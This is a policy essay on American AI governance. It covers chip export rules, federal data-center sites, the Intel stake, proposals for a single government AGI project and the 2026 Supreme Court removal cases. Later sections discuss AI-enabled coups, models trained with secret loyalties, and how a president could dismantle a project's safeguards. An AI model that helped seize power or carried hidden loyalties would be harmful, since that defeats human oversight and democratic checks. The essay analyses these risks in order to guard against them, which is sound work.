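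The Brennan Center reports that some observers suspected the letter continued the Pentagon's feud with Anthropic, which the administration's allies denied. The evidence is circumstantial. The White House and Anthropic had been talking constructively about Mythos in April, and officials pursuing a vendetta would probably not have relented in under three weeks. The simplest explanation may be that officials received an alarming report and Congress had given them no power designed for responding to it. Several bills would now create one.

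Commerce acted by private letter and published no criteria, so nobody outside the government can check whether it would have treated a company it favored the same way. A future Commerce Secretary could send a similar letter to any developer, and no ruling on the theory behind the letter prevents this.

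## Chips, data center sites and power

When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew his controls on Anthropic's models, the company could switch the models back on. Decisions about physical infrastructure are often harder to reverse, which makes infrastructure well suited to lock-in. A new president can change the policy that sent chips to Abu Dhabi or put a power plant in Tennessee, but the chips and the plant will still be there.

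*Political Entrenchment and Public Law* (Levinson and Sachs, 2015) gives a general account of how politicians entrench policies, making them harder to change than they otherwise would or should be. They can do this formally, through the rules for changing laws, as the Constitution does by requiring very large majorities for amendments. Courts don't let a legislature pass a statute that can't be repealed, but politicians can get a similar effect by adopting policies that strengthen their allies or weaken their opponents, changing who belongs to the political community (through immigration law, for example), or moving a decision to a body that listens to their allies.

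Their best example is Social Security, the federal pension program. Congress faces no special legal barrier to repealing it, but the program created millions of defenders, as President Franklin Roosevelt intended. A data center can work similarly on a smaller scale, because the county that taxes it and the company that runs it will both lobby to keep it open. An exported chip fits this account less well, because it stays abroad even if the policy has no supporters left. The government has no practical way to get it back.

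### The diffusion rule

Biden's Commerce Department issued its main rule on chip exports, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, on January 15, 2025, five days before he left office. The rule divided countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy advanced chips with few limits, China and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost none, and most other countries faced caps. According to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, the rule aimed to limit adversaries' access to what they need to train advanced AI and to keep most AI data centers in the United States and allied countries.

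The rule's controls on model weights would have been the first of their kind, according to the law firm Steptoe. Most of the rule's requirements were due to take effect on May 15, but on May 13 the Trump administration announced that it would rescind and replace the rule, and that Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would not enforce it in the meantime. Because Biden had waited until his last week in office to issue the rule, few companies had spent much money complying with it, so few had a reason to defend it.

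The Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule through a press release but had more difficulty repealing it. BIS sent a replacement to the White House for review in February 2026 and withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). Then the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, decided in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release was itself a rule. Commerce should therefore have submitted it to Congress, which could have voted to disapprove it.

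The law firm Pillsbury concluded after GAO's decision that Biden's rule was still legally in effect. Because the government has five years to bring a case, a later administration could in theory penalize a company for exports it made relying on the press release. A court would probably sympathize with the company, but a careful exporter can't be sure of that. Felice Laird, a former Commerce official who advises exporters, had already complained about the half-finished repeal in June 2025, telling a Commerce advisory committee to "either fix it or don't," according to Export Compliance Daily's *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say* (2025).

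The delay probably happened because officials had not agreed on a replacement and could manage without one. Procedure doesn't explain it, since the Export Control Reform Act lets BIS change a rule without public comment and put the change into effect the day it is published.

### Nvidia's sales to China

Trump's policy on chip sales to China changed several times within a year. In April 2025 his administration told Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, that it needed a license to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to satisfy earlier controls. Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory and purchase commitments it could no longer use. In July the administration said it would grant licenses, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales. On December 8, Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the much more powerful H200,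 this time in return for 25 percent.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made that announcement a formal rule in January. Officials now review applications for such licenses case by case instead of presuming they will deny them. To qualify, a chip must score below 21,000 in total processing performance, which is its peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each value it handles. The rule also limits how fast the chip can move data to and from memory. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so it scores 15,832 (1,979 × 8). Nvidia's newer Blackwell chip, the B200, performs about 4,500 trillion and scores 36,000.

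A company's total shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers. If Nvidia had sold 400,000 H200s for use in the United States, it could send China up to 200,000. That ceiling will stop rising as American customers move to newer chips. An American laboratory with no ties to the seller must test a sample of each shipment, and exporters must show that the sales won't delay orders from American customers.

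The payment raises a legal problem, because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for license applications. The administration seems to have responded by collecting the money earlier. The law firm Baker McKenzie explains that the chips, which are made abroad, apparently have to enter the United States first, where the government charges a 25 percent tariff on them. On $10 billion of chips the government would collect $2.5 billion, which a later president would have to give up to end the sales. That is too little in a federal budget of trillions to stop a president from ending them, but it gives officials a reason to favor a trade they once treated as a security risk.

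### Deals in the Gulf

Trump toured the Gulf the same week his administration dropped the diffusion rule, which would have capped chip sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. During the trip, he and the Emirati president unveiled plans for an AI campus in Abu Dhabi that would eventually use five gigawatts of power, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors. Press reports described an understanding that the Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved far fewer, up to 35,000 Blackwell chips each for the Emirati company G42 and the Saudi company Humain.

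Approving chips in batches leaves a later president some control, since a campus needs replacements and upgrades for as long as it operates. But refusing gets harder as more of the campus is built. A president who stopped the sales could leave American companies with half-empty buildings in Abu Dhabi, and the Emirates might fill them with Chinese chips.

### Congress and the defense bill

Congress now wants more control over these decisions. On December 8, 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defense bill. The bill would give Congress power over exports of advanced chips, make businesses track their chips to combat smuggling, and press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official under Biden, told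 Shepardson and Freifeld that the bill would also ban exports of Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and require licenses for remote access to AI chips.

The White House resisted a similar idea last year. The Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have given American buyers priority over Chinese ones, but a lobbying effort led by Nvidia and supported by the White House got it removed from the 2025 defense bill, according to The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). The mood changed after lawmakers questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about whether smugglers had diverted the company's chips to China.

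In the meantime, the executive branch had adopted part of the idea by rule. Senator Jim Banks (2026) says the H200 rule incorporated the core principles of GAIN AI, and he presents his later bill, the AI OVERWATCH Act, as a way to write that rule into law. If the bill passed, a later president could not drop those conditions by announcement alone.

Congress's power to review individual sales would be weak. Under the House version of OVERWATCH, as the House Foreign Affairs Committee describes it, the administration would have to notify Congress before approving sales to China and several other countries, and Congress would have 30 days to block them by joint resolution. The president could veto that resolution, and overriding the veto would take two-thirds of both chambers. Congress has reviewed arms sales in much the same way for decades and has never blocked one with such a resolution. The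 notification would still make each sale public enough to debate.

The Blackwell ban would give a president less discretion, but only for 18 months. If Trump signed the bill in December 2026, that period would end in June 2028, seven months before the next president takes office. The ban would therefore restrain the current president, whose officials wrote the H200 rule, but might not restrain his successor. The same bill would forbid Chinese vehicles until at least 2042, in effect making permanent a policy that the Biden administration imposed by regulation in early 2025.

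### Federal land

Biden issued Executive Order 14141 on January 14, 2025, the same week as the diffusion rule. It required the Defense and Energy departments to find at least three sites each where companies could lease federal land and build data centers for frontier AI, if possible by the end of 2027. Developers would pay the full cost, provide enough new clean power for the centers, and meet labor standards.

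Trump revoked many of Biden's orders on his first day but kept this one for six months. In April 2025 his Energy Department used the idea to offer 16 possible sites, also aiming to have data centers operating by the end of 2027. Trump's July 23 order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, revoked Biden's and dropped the clean power and labor conditions. It favored gas, coal, nuclear and geothermal plants, and offered faster environmental reviews to projects that would add more than 100 megawatts of demand or meet other tests. The next day the department chose four sites: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge in Tennessee, Paducah in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina.

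Both presidents chose to use federal land, though under different conditions. They wanted data centers built quickly, and the government already owned sites with power lines and security fences. A successor who disagreed could stop offering land with a single order, but that order would not cancel leases that companies had already signed. In August 2025, for example, the Energy Department leased 100 acres at Paducah for several decades to General Matter, which plans to enrich uranium there for nuclear fuel. The next president would inherit that lease even if demand from AI disappeared.

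### Pressure on the power regulators

Presidents have less direct control over electricity. States regulate most power plants and local connections. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), federal bodies with members from both parties, make many of the remaining decisions.

In October 2025 Energy Secretary Chris Wright told FERC to consider a rule that would put grid connections for customers using more than 20 megawatts under federal control, and to finish by the end of April 2026. An older law lets the secretary propose a rule and set a deadline, but FERC decides whether to adopt it. Adopting the rule would shift authority from the states to the federal government, and a later president could use that authority to slow data centers down. Levinson and Sachs would recognize the method as moving a decision to a friendlier body, though that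 body may not stay friendly.

Trump pressed the NRC harder, ordering it in May 2025 to decide applications for new reactors within 18 months and to rewrite its regulations. In June he fired Christopher Hanson, a Democratic commissioner whose term ran to 2029, without giving a specific reason. In December the commission's staff finished the safety review of TerraPower's planned reactor in Wyoming nine months ahead of schedule. Trump's order doesn't fully explain the early finish, since the review began under Biden, who in 2024 signed a law meant to speed up licensing. Faster review is one of the few parts of this policy that a successor from either party would probably keep.

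Wright also has emergency powers. In May 2025 he ordered the J. H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, days before it was due to close. Each order lasts up to 90 days, and he kept renewing it. A successor could let the order lapse, and the plant would close. If Wright had let the owner close and demolish the plant, no later order could have reopened it.

### The government's shares in Intel

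On August 22, 2025, Intel, the largest American chipmaker with its own factories, announced that the government would buy about 10 percent of the company. The government paid $8.9 billion for 433.3 million shares at $20.47 each. Most of the money came from unpaid grants that the Biden administration had awarded Intel under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip factories. Two weeks before the announcement, Trump had demanded that Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, resign.

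A reasonable case for the deal is that taxpayers were going to give Intel the money anyway and now share in any profit. But according to Intel, the government also gave up the provisions that let officials take back $2.2 billion in earlier grants or share in profits from them. A president who thinks Intel has broken its promises can sell the shares but can't use those provisions to recover the grants.

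The government has no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, but it can buy another 5 percent of the company at $20 a share if Intel gives up majority control of its factories within five years. This discourages a breakup because other shareholders would lose value if the government bought at well below the market price. The option outlasts Trump's term. The government also licenses exports by Intel's competitors, including Nvidia and AMD, so any president has a financial reason to treat Intel gently while the government holds the shares.

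### From orders to exported chips

The table ranks eight methods of locking in policy from the easiest to undo to the hardest.

| Method | Example | Legal cost of reversing it | Practical cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive order | Biden's order on federal land | A new order | Staff time already spent |
| Export license | Nvidia's H20 sales to China | A decision by Commerce | Unsold stock; $4.5 billion for Nvidia in 2025 |
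| Formal rule | The diffusion rule | A new rule, without public comment for export controls | Doubt about which rules apply |
| Equity stake | Intel | A sale of the shares | A lower share price, though the government gets cash |
| Personnel | Commissioners at the NRC | Dismissal, where the law allows it, and Senate confirmation | Months of vacancies, and years to replace lost expertise |
| Long contract or lease | General Matter's land at Paducah | Termination under the lease, or damages | Compensation, and warier investors |
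| Completed building | TSMC's first factory in Arizona | A purchase at fair value, or new limits on its use | Billions of dollars, plus lost jobs and output |
| Exported chip | Nvidia chips already at Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries | New controls on use or repairs, hard to enforce abroad | The chip keeps working until it wears out |

The equity stake is the hardest to rank. A president could sell the shares over a few months and get money back, which isn't true of a canceled lease, even though taking the stake looks like a radical step. Personnel ranks above formal rules because of the staff below the leadership. A new president can replace a commissioner fairly quickly, but an engineer who has left the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for a reactor company may not return.

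A lease or contract doesn't prevent the government from changing policy, but it can make the government pay damages for doing so. In *United States v. Winstar* (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable after Congress passed a banking law that broke promises regulators had made to savings banks. A lease offers less protection when the president is willing to act first and defend the action in court later. In August 2025, the Interior Department stopped work on Revolution Wind, a wind farm off Rhode Island on leased federal seabed, when it was about 80 percent complete. A judge let work resume a month later, but the developers estimated that the delay had cost them more than $2 million a day.

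The politics of a subsidized chip factory can change once it is built. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, announced its Arizona project during Trump's first term, and Biden's administration awarded the company $6.6 billion under the CHIPS Act. In March 2025 Trump called the act "a horrible, horrible thing" and asked Congress to get rid of it. By October the factory was making Blackwell chips for Nvidia, and his administration was presenting such work as its own success.

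Exported chips come last because officials can do so little about them. On May 31, 2026, Commerce issued guidance that selling high-end chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China requires a license, but it let companies keep using chips they had already bought. FDD (2026), a brief from the hawkish Foundation for Defense of Democracies, takes this as a sign that American firms had made illicit sales. Even if that is right, the buyers still have the chips. Under the defense bill's tracking requirements, officials might learn where a chip has gone, but they would then have to persuade a foreign government to seize it.

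However, the decisions that are hardest to undo don't necessarily have the longest-lasting effects. Selling H200s to China is irreversible but may matter little by 2032, because chips lose much of their value within a few years as better ones appear. A nuclear plant may run for sixty years or more, so a hurried decision about a reactor could still affect electricity bills or safety in the 2080s. Federal preemption of state AI laws is another method of lock-in, and it doesn't require building anything.

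### Whether presidents should lock policy in

One argument for lock-in is that it protects investors from political risk. Suppose a data center costs $10 billion and would earn $1.5 billion a year for ten years, a total of $15 billion. If there is a 30 percent chance that a new president will shut it down after four years, when it has earned $6 billion, the expected total falls to $12.3 billion (0.7 × 15 + 0.3 × 6). After interest, the investors may well lose money. They will then either build elsewhere or demand a subsidy, which makes the public pay for a risk that a firm promise would have removed.

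Allies need stable rules for similar reasons. In January 2025 the United States announced limits on how many chips most countries could buy, then withdrew them four months later. A government planning a national computing center might reasonably buy from a country whose rules change less often, even if its chips are worse. Safety measures also depend on stable rules, since few people will spend years building a secure testing site that the next administration may close.

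The case against lock-in is that voters choose a new president partly to change things. If the outgoing president has signed forty-year leases and shipped the chips, the new one can change less than voters expected. Levinson and Sachs point out that courts and scholars condemn unrepealable statutes but mostly ignore functional methods that can have the same result. They are also unsure where entrenchment ends and ordinary politics begins. That line is hard to draw for infrastructure because every dam and highway binds later voters to some extent, and a government that refused to bind them at all could build very little.

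The more practical objection is that the policy might be wrong. The Cairo Review's 2025 essay *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that chip controls have disrupted the industry at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars, provoked China into restricting rare earth exports, and blocked cooperation on AI safety, while companies such as DeepSeek built advanced models anyway. The essay seems too confident that Chinese developers have little or no link to the military, and DeepSeek's success doesn't show what Chinese companies could have done with more chips. But if the essay is even half right, a statute that fixed the controls in place for decades would be a mistake.

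Supporters of export controls can answer that wrongly allowing sales is harder to undo than wrongly banning them, because a president can lift a ban next year but can't recall the chips sold this year. That is a good argument for caution about exports, but it is incomplete, because a ban gives Chinese companies a reason to build their own chip industry, and lifting the ban later wouldn't make them stop.

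It seems reasonable to make the terms of a deal harder to change than rules based on forecasts about technology. A company that builds on federal land should know what it will receive if a later president cancels the lease, so that voters can change course at a known price. A limit on chip exports should expire unless Congress renews it, because nobody knows which chips will matter in 2042. The 18-month ban in the defense bill follows that approach, although chips sold after it ended would still be hard to recover.

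## A single government AI project

Some people want the US government to build the most advanced AI itself, in one project, and to keep private companies from competing with it. The usual goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at almost every mental task. A president in charge of such a project would direct the work instead of licensing or pressuring the companies that do it. No other proposal would give a president so much control over AI, and the next president would inherit the trained models and staff as well as the legal powers.

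In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI. The Pentagon's confrontation with Anthropic then brought the question of nationalization into public view, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?*

A complete takeover still looks unlikely. *Soft Nationalization* points out that frontier AI has more than $1 trillion in private funding and tens of thousands of participants, unlike any industry governments have nationalized. It predicts that officials will gain control gradually, through many separate measures. Events in 2026 fit that prediction fairly well. OpenAI discussed giving the government a 5 percent stake, worth about $42.6 billion, and proposed that every other leading American developer give the same share, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI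 floats 5 percent government stake days after Washington delayed GPT-5.6*. Those talks were at an early stage, and a deal might need an act of Congress.

A president might also try to create a single project without owning any company. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) suggests that the government might use the Defense Production Act to claim so many chips that nobody else could train a frontier model, but adds that people dispute whether this would work, especially without approval from Congress or the courts.

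### The case for one project

Competing companies have a reason to release models before they finish testing them. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that Anthropic's safety policy let the company lower its own safeguards if a less careful developer was overtaking it. A single project could set one threshold for stopping, and no domestic competitor would gain by ignoring it. However, the 2024 commission wanted a project for nearly the opposite reason, which was to race China.

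A second argument for a single project is security. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by the research organization RAND that found that, without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing a model's weights. One project would have fewer systems to defend, and the intelligence agencies could help defend them.

Supporters also argue that decisions this important belong to the public, because voters can replace a president they distrust but not the head of an AI company. Private contractors help build American nuclear weapons, but none of them decides when to use one. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* makes the milder proposal of turning the two companies into national laboratories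 under democratic control if they fail financially.

The comparison between AI and nuclear weapons is common but contested. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that such analogies are misdirecting AI policy. One difference is that ordinary people had no use for an atomic bomb, so a government monopoly did not deprive them of anything they would have used. More than a billion people use AI, and a government with a monopoly on it could decide how good a model each of them gets.

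### Forethought's analysis

Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, published *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* in 2024. The paper, which Forethought calls a rough note, concludes that a single project is "probably net bad", mainly because it would concentrate power, but that the answer is very uncertain.

The note accepts that one project would reduce racing among Western developers, though perhaps not by much, because teams inside a project can race each other and regulation could slow separate companies. Competition also does some good, since companies examine each other's models and publish safety research to look responsible.

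A single project could help or hurt the United States in its race with China. If American developers were nine months ahead and pooling all their chips extended the lead to fifteen, the project could spend some of the extra time on testing. But if China responded by pooling its own chips and made up six months, the lead would return to nine. A project sold to the public as a way to beat China might also be politically hard to pause, however large its lead.

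It is also uncertain whether a single project would improve security. It would be harder to steal from, but it would be a more valuable target and might provoke earlier and more serious attacks. If it grew large enough, it would have more employees and buildings to protect than the separate companies had. Forethought thinks the government could provide or require strong security at several companies instead.

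Forethought is more confident about power. It describes several ways in which competing developers limit what any one of them can do:

- Competitors have the expertise to notice wrongdoing and a motive to expose it. This includes a "secret loyalty", where someone trains a model to serve one person's interests without others knowing.
- A company has to sell good models to keep its customers, so people outside it get access to advanced AI. A project without competitors could keep its best models to itself.
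- A president has limited time. The fewer projects there are, the more closely the White House can manage each one, and the less independent it will be.

A well-designed project could copy some of these protections, for example by letting many companies adapt its models and sell access to them. But Forethought points out that such arrangements would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", so the government could abandon them more easily. It also reports finding no plan that would stop a project from ignoring its checks and balances once it had enormous power.

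The events of 2026 support parts of this analysis and weaken others. Competition did not give the public access to Mythos, but OpenAI soon matched the model, so nobody had exclusive use of its abilities for long. Forethought assumed that regulating a race between Western companies was "pretty feasible". The September accord creates no legal duties, which suggests this was optimistic. This is one of several assumptions that Forethought says would change its view if they proved wrong.

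### Powers that outlive their creators

Some people oppose the project because, like any large new power, it would outlast the terms of the officials who created it. Its supporters can choose its purpose and its first director, but not the president who will run it in twelve years. These opponents think the project should be judged by what the worst likely president could do with it, and that it shouldn't be created if that is bad enough.

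Tabarrok (2024), in *AI Regulation is Unsafe*, gives a version of this argument based on incentives. Politicians mostly answer to domestic voters at the next election, whereas most of the damage from an AI catastrophe would fall on foreigners and future generations. Governments also want military power. They strictly restricted civilian uses of nuclear technology but still raced each other to build nuclear weapons. Tabarrok expects them to treat AI the same way, slowing useful products while pushing ahead with the most dangerous ones.

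Tabarrok's main example of a power whose purpose changed is the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of their decisions. Environmentalists won it around 1970. He argues that it now obstructs wind and solar farms, while oil and gas projects have exemptions. He writes that the powers environmentalists asked for "have been repurposed in service of default govt incentives".

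This shows that people can use laws in ways lawmakers did not intend, but those who use environmental reviews to block projects are often private opponents who sue, not presidents. The laws that officials used against Anthropic are closer examples because the executive branch itself found the new use.

Tabarrok's essay appeared on LessWrong, a forum where many people worry about AI catastrophe. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, replied that supporters of regulation already know it often goes wrong, but support it because they think a world without it is in even greater danger. Richard Ngo objected that people who believe everything is doomed can justify almost any gamble. He thought the regulation they want might itself cause a catastrophe, through totalitarianism or because governments might be worse than companies at making AI behave as intended.

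A commenter called cousin_it asked why someone who distrusts governments for thinking only about the next election would trust companies that think only about the next quarter. Tabarrok replied that companies take more account of the future than this suggests. In his example, a farmer about to retire won't ruin the soil because that would lower the price of the farm, but a politician about to leave office has no such asset to sell.

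The farm example works because the buyer would bear the cost of ruined soil. If an AI company risks a disaster that would mostly hurt other people, its share price reflects only the harm it might have to pay for, and its shareholders can't lose more than they invested. Tabarrok concedes that companies' incentives are badly wrong in important ways, but argues that this doesn't show government would improve them.

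Another commenter observed that a lack of regulation doesn't stop a government from working on AI. This is a serious gap in the argument against creating new powers, because without a suitable law, a president may stretch one that doesn't fit, as Lutnick arguably did in June 2026. A narrow statute with clear limits could leave a president less discretion than an old, vague one.

That reply works better for a licensing law than for a single project. A president can quickly stretch the meaning of a statute, but can't quickly create a trained model, the data centers to run it, and a staff used to taking orders from the White House. If a cautious president builds those things for good reasons, a reckless successor will have them from the first day in office.

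### A calculation about successors

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the successor. Suppose that each four-year term has a 20 percent chance of a president who would misuse the project. This number is only an illustration. If the terms are independent, the chance that nobody misuses it in five terms is 0.8⁵, or about 33 percent. The chance of at least one president who does is

1 − 0.8⁵ ≈ 67 percent

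That doesn't settle the matter, because four good terms might be worth one bad one. Let B be the benefit from a term of good use and H the harm from a term of misuse. For a single term, the project is worth creating only if

0.8 × B > 0.2 × H, or H < 4 × B

If good use has a value of 10 and misuse has a value of −30, the expected value is 2 (0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30). If misuse has a value of −50, the expected value is −2.

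The calculation wrongly treats the terms as independent, since many presidents serve two. If three people fill the five terms, the chance that at least one of them misuses the project falls to 49 percent, although a president who misused it would then often have eight years in office. The 20 percent figure might also be too low, because the prospect of controlling the most powerful AI could attract candidates who would misuse it.

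The most important omission is that misuse might not end with the president's term. Suppose the first president to misuse the project uses it to stay in power, or to install loyal successors, for the rest of the five terms. The expected number of good terms is then 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ + 0.8⁴ + 0.8⁵, or about 2.7, and the expected number of bad terms is about 2.3. In that case, the project is worth creating only if each bad term does less than about 1.2 times as much harm as a good term does good. Over ten terms instead of five, this limit falls below 0.6.

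The calculation also leaves out the real alternative, which is to leave advanced AI with companies. If one company would hold the same power and be just as likely to misuse it, with the same results, the two options would be equally good whatever the size of H. With several companies, there is a higher chance that at least one misuses its power, but the others may be able to resist it. Supporters of a single project therefore need to show that a series of unknown presidents would be less dangerous than several competing companies that remain subject to law.

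### The proposed safeguards

Hastings-Woodhouse proposes ways to make a single government AI project safer, without taking a position on whether the government should create one. Several of her proposals come from other dangerous industries. Any member of the technical staff could stop a training run immediately, much as a worker on a Toyota assembly line can pull a cord to halt production. Keeping the run stopped would require approval from increasingly senior people. Staff could also file a formal objection through a representative who keeps their names secret, and a panel would have to resolve it.

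Her main safeguard is a civilian board of technical experts. Staff would have to convince it that a model was safe before training it, using it inside the project, or giving it access to new systems, and could go ahead only if a supermajority of the board agreed. Congress would give the board this authority by statute. She suggests appointing its members roughly as members of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board are appointed. The president chooses up to five members, no more than three from one party, and the Senate confirms them. That board can only make recommendations, but hers could block the project from going ahead.

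The president could order an immediate halt alone but would need the board's consent to resume. This is sensible because an unnecessary pause usually does less damage than an unsafe training run. A special inspector general with technical expertise would check whether the project followed its own rules.

Hastings-Woodhouse designed these measures mainly to catch AI that escapes human control. Her proposal leaves the dangers of concentrated power out of scope, except that it limits the board to questions of technical safety. An obedient model could pass every checkpoint and still help a president seize power.

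*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) argues that AI could make it easier to seize power illegally. Doing so normally requires the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse. If AI can do their work, that protection disappears. The danger grows if AI systems are loyal to an institution's leader rather than to the law, if someone has given them secret loyalties, or if a few people have exclusive access to the most capable models.

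They propose that developers train models to refuse to help with a coup, let outsiders check them for secret loyalties, and share advanced capabilities among several independent groups. They also propose that the military buy AI from more than one supplier, that no single person control much of its AI, and that Congress have its own technical experts. They recommend avoiding a single project unless it is necessary to reduce other risks, and designing any such project to withstand an attempted coup.

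A third set of safeguards relies on foreign governments. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) proposes a project with nine founding countries, in which the United States would have 52 percent of the votes. That would let it decide most matters alone, but decisions about a model's goals or release would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six founders. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, along with a switch that could shut down the data centers.

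The table shows what a president could do about the main safeguards without Congress, assuming the project is under the president's control.

| Safeguard | Could a president remove it alone? |
|---|---|
| Staff power to stop a training run | Yes, by changing the project's rules, unless a statute guarantees it |
| Protection for staff who object | Partly; the laws remain, but the president chooses officials who enforce them |
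| Board with binding votes | Not the board itself, but perhaps its members, depending on the courts |
| Special inspector general | Usually, by dismissal, though the law may require notice to Congress |
| Models that refuse to help with a coup | Yes, if engineers agree to retrain them |
| Several suppliers of military AI | Yes, if it is only Pentagon policy; not lawfully if a statute requires it |
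| Experts who work for Congress | No, but the president can withhold information from them |
| Weights split among countries | No, if the encryption works and the president hasn't already obtained a usable copy |

Recent experience suggests the legal protections are weaker than they look. In 2025, Trump fired a Democratic member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, another of Hastings-Woodhouse's models for the board. In January of that year, he also dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law requires. A federal judge later found the inspectors general's dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

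Removing every board member, as Kennedy did with the vaccine committee, would lawfully halt the project. A president who wanted it to continue would have to find new members whom the Senate would accept. That might not be hard if the president's party controlled the Senate, and the limit of three members from one party wouldn't exclude an independent who agreed with the president on everything.

Congress might do better to rely on the Government Accountability Office for audits, since only Congress can remove the office's head. Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that the office has enough technical expertise. Congress could pay for more expertise, but it can't easily make an inspector general independent of the president.

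The international safeguards are the hardest for a president to remove legally, but they might fail in practice. Half of the data centers would be on American soil, and running the model requires assembling the weights in usable form. A president willing to break the agreement could send troops to a data center while the model was running. The foreign leaders would then have to use their switches before anyone disconnected the switches or copied the weights.

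Forethought's 2024 note suggests a more limited project that would only train base models and test their safety. It would have to share models nearly as good as its best with several private companies, which could adapt them and sell access. This would leave more of the expertise outside government, and the companies would notice quickly if a president cut them off. But they would still depend on the project for every new model, so a president could punish one of them by delivering its next model late.

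## The Supreme Court on independent agencies

A board that can block a government AI project restrains the president only if the president can't fire and replace its members. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court decided two cases about when Congress can prevent such firings. In *Trump v. Slaughter*, six justices overruled a 1935 precedent, *Humphrey's Executor*, and let the president dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at will. In *Trump v. Cook*, five justices let Lisa Cook remain a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, while she fights her dismissal. Only Chief Justice John Roberts, who wrote both majority opinions, and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in both majorities.

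### The accountability argument

Congress created the FTC in 1914 to stop unfair methods of competition. Its five members serve seven-year terms, and no more than three may come from one party. The law let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In March 2025 Trump fired the two Democrats, telling them their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

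She relied on *Humphrey's Executor*. President Franklin Roosevelt had fired William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, to replace him with someone more sympathetic. The Court ruled unanimously that the removal protection was valid and that Roosevelt had violated it. It reasoned that the FTC's work resembled a legislature's or a court's more than the executive's. Congress later created dozens of agencies with similar protection.

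Roberts rejected that reasoning. In his view, the Constitution gives the executive power to one president, who can't carry out every law alone and has to act through subordinates. If the president can't fire them, they can use the president's power against the president's wishes, and voters no longer know who is responsible. The framers considered giving the president a council but rejected the idea, partly because, as Alexander Hamilton put it, a plural executive "tends to conceal faults and destroy responsibility". With one person in charge, Roberts wrote, people "know whom to blame—and whom to fire". He added that an agency insulated from the president is still subject to politics, because it tends to become more obedient to Congress. For this he cited a 2001 article by Elena Kagan, now a justice, who dissented in this case.

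The strongest democratic case against an independent AI regulator is that voters who dislike its decisions need someone they can vote out. A board that licensed frontier models would have to weigh the risk of a disaster against jobs, medical research and competition with China. Experts can estimate some of those effects but have no special authority to decide how much each one matters. In *The Supreme Court's Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, MacCarthy (2026) asks whether anyone wants a president who cannot deliver the protections he or she campaigned on.

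Removal protection can also keep officials captured by industry in office. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote in a concurring opinion that Humphrey seems to have owed his job to party loyalty, and perhaps to his close connections with lumber companies that an FTC investigation had embarrassed.

But a presidential election is an imprecise way to hold one agency to account. Voters choose a president on every issue at once, and a president in a second term can't run again. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, accepted that accountability matters but argued that the Constitution also values stability and impartiality. In her view, Congress and more than a dozen presidents had struck a reasonable balance, and the Court had no good reason to undo it.

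### Powers that pass to the president

Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Slaughter* but worried about its effects. Congress had let independent agencies write rules and judge disputes, perhaps because it believed presidents couldn't control the agencies. The president now controls those powers and can combine them. Gorsuch imagined a company out of favor with the White House that fends off one agency's investigation and then faces a hostile rule from another. AI companies have reason to take this risk seriously, since the Pentagon and the Commerce Department both acted against Anthropic within four months in 2026.

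Congress can't easily take such powers back. It can delegate them by a simple majority if the president agrees, but a later president will probably veto a bill to reclaim them. Gorsuch wants the courts to respond by enforcing limits on how much lawmaking Congress can hand to anyone else. If they do, a statute that merely required an AI regulator to prevent "unreasonable risks" might not survive. Congress would have to specify more of the details itself, such as which models to test and for which dangers. That would leave the president less discretion, but the details would soon be out of date.

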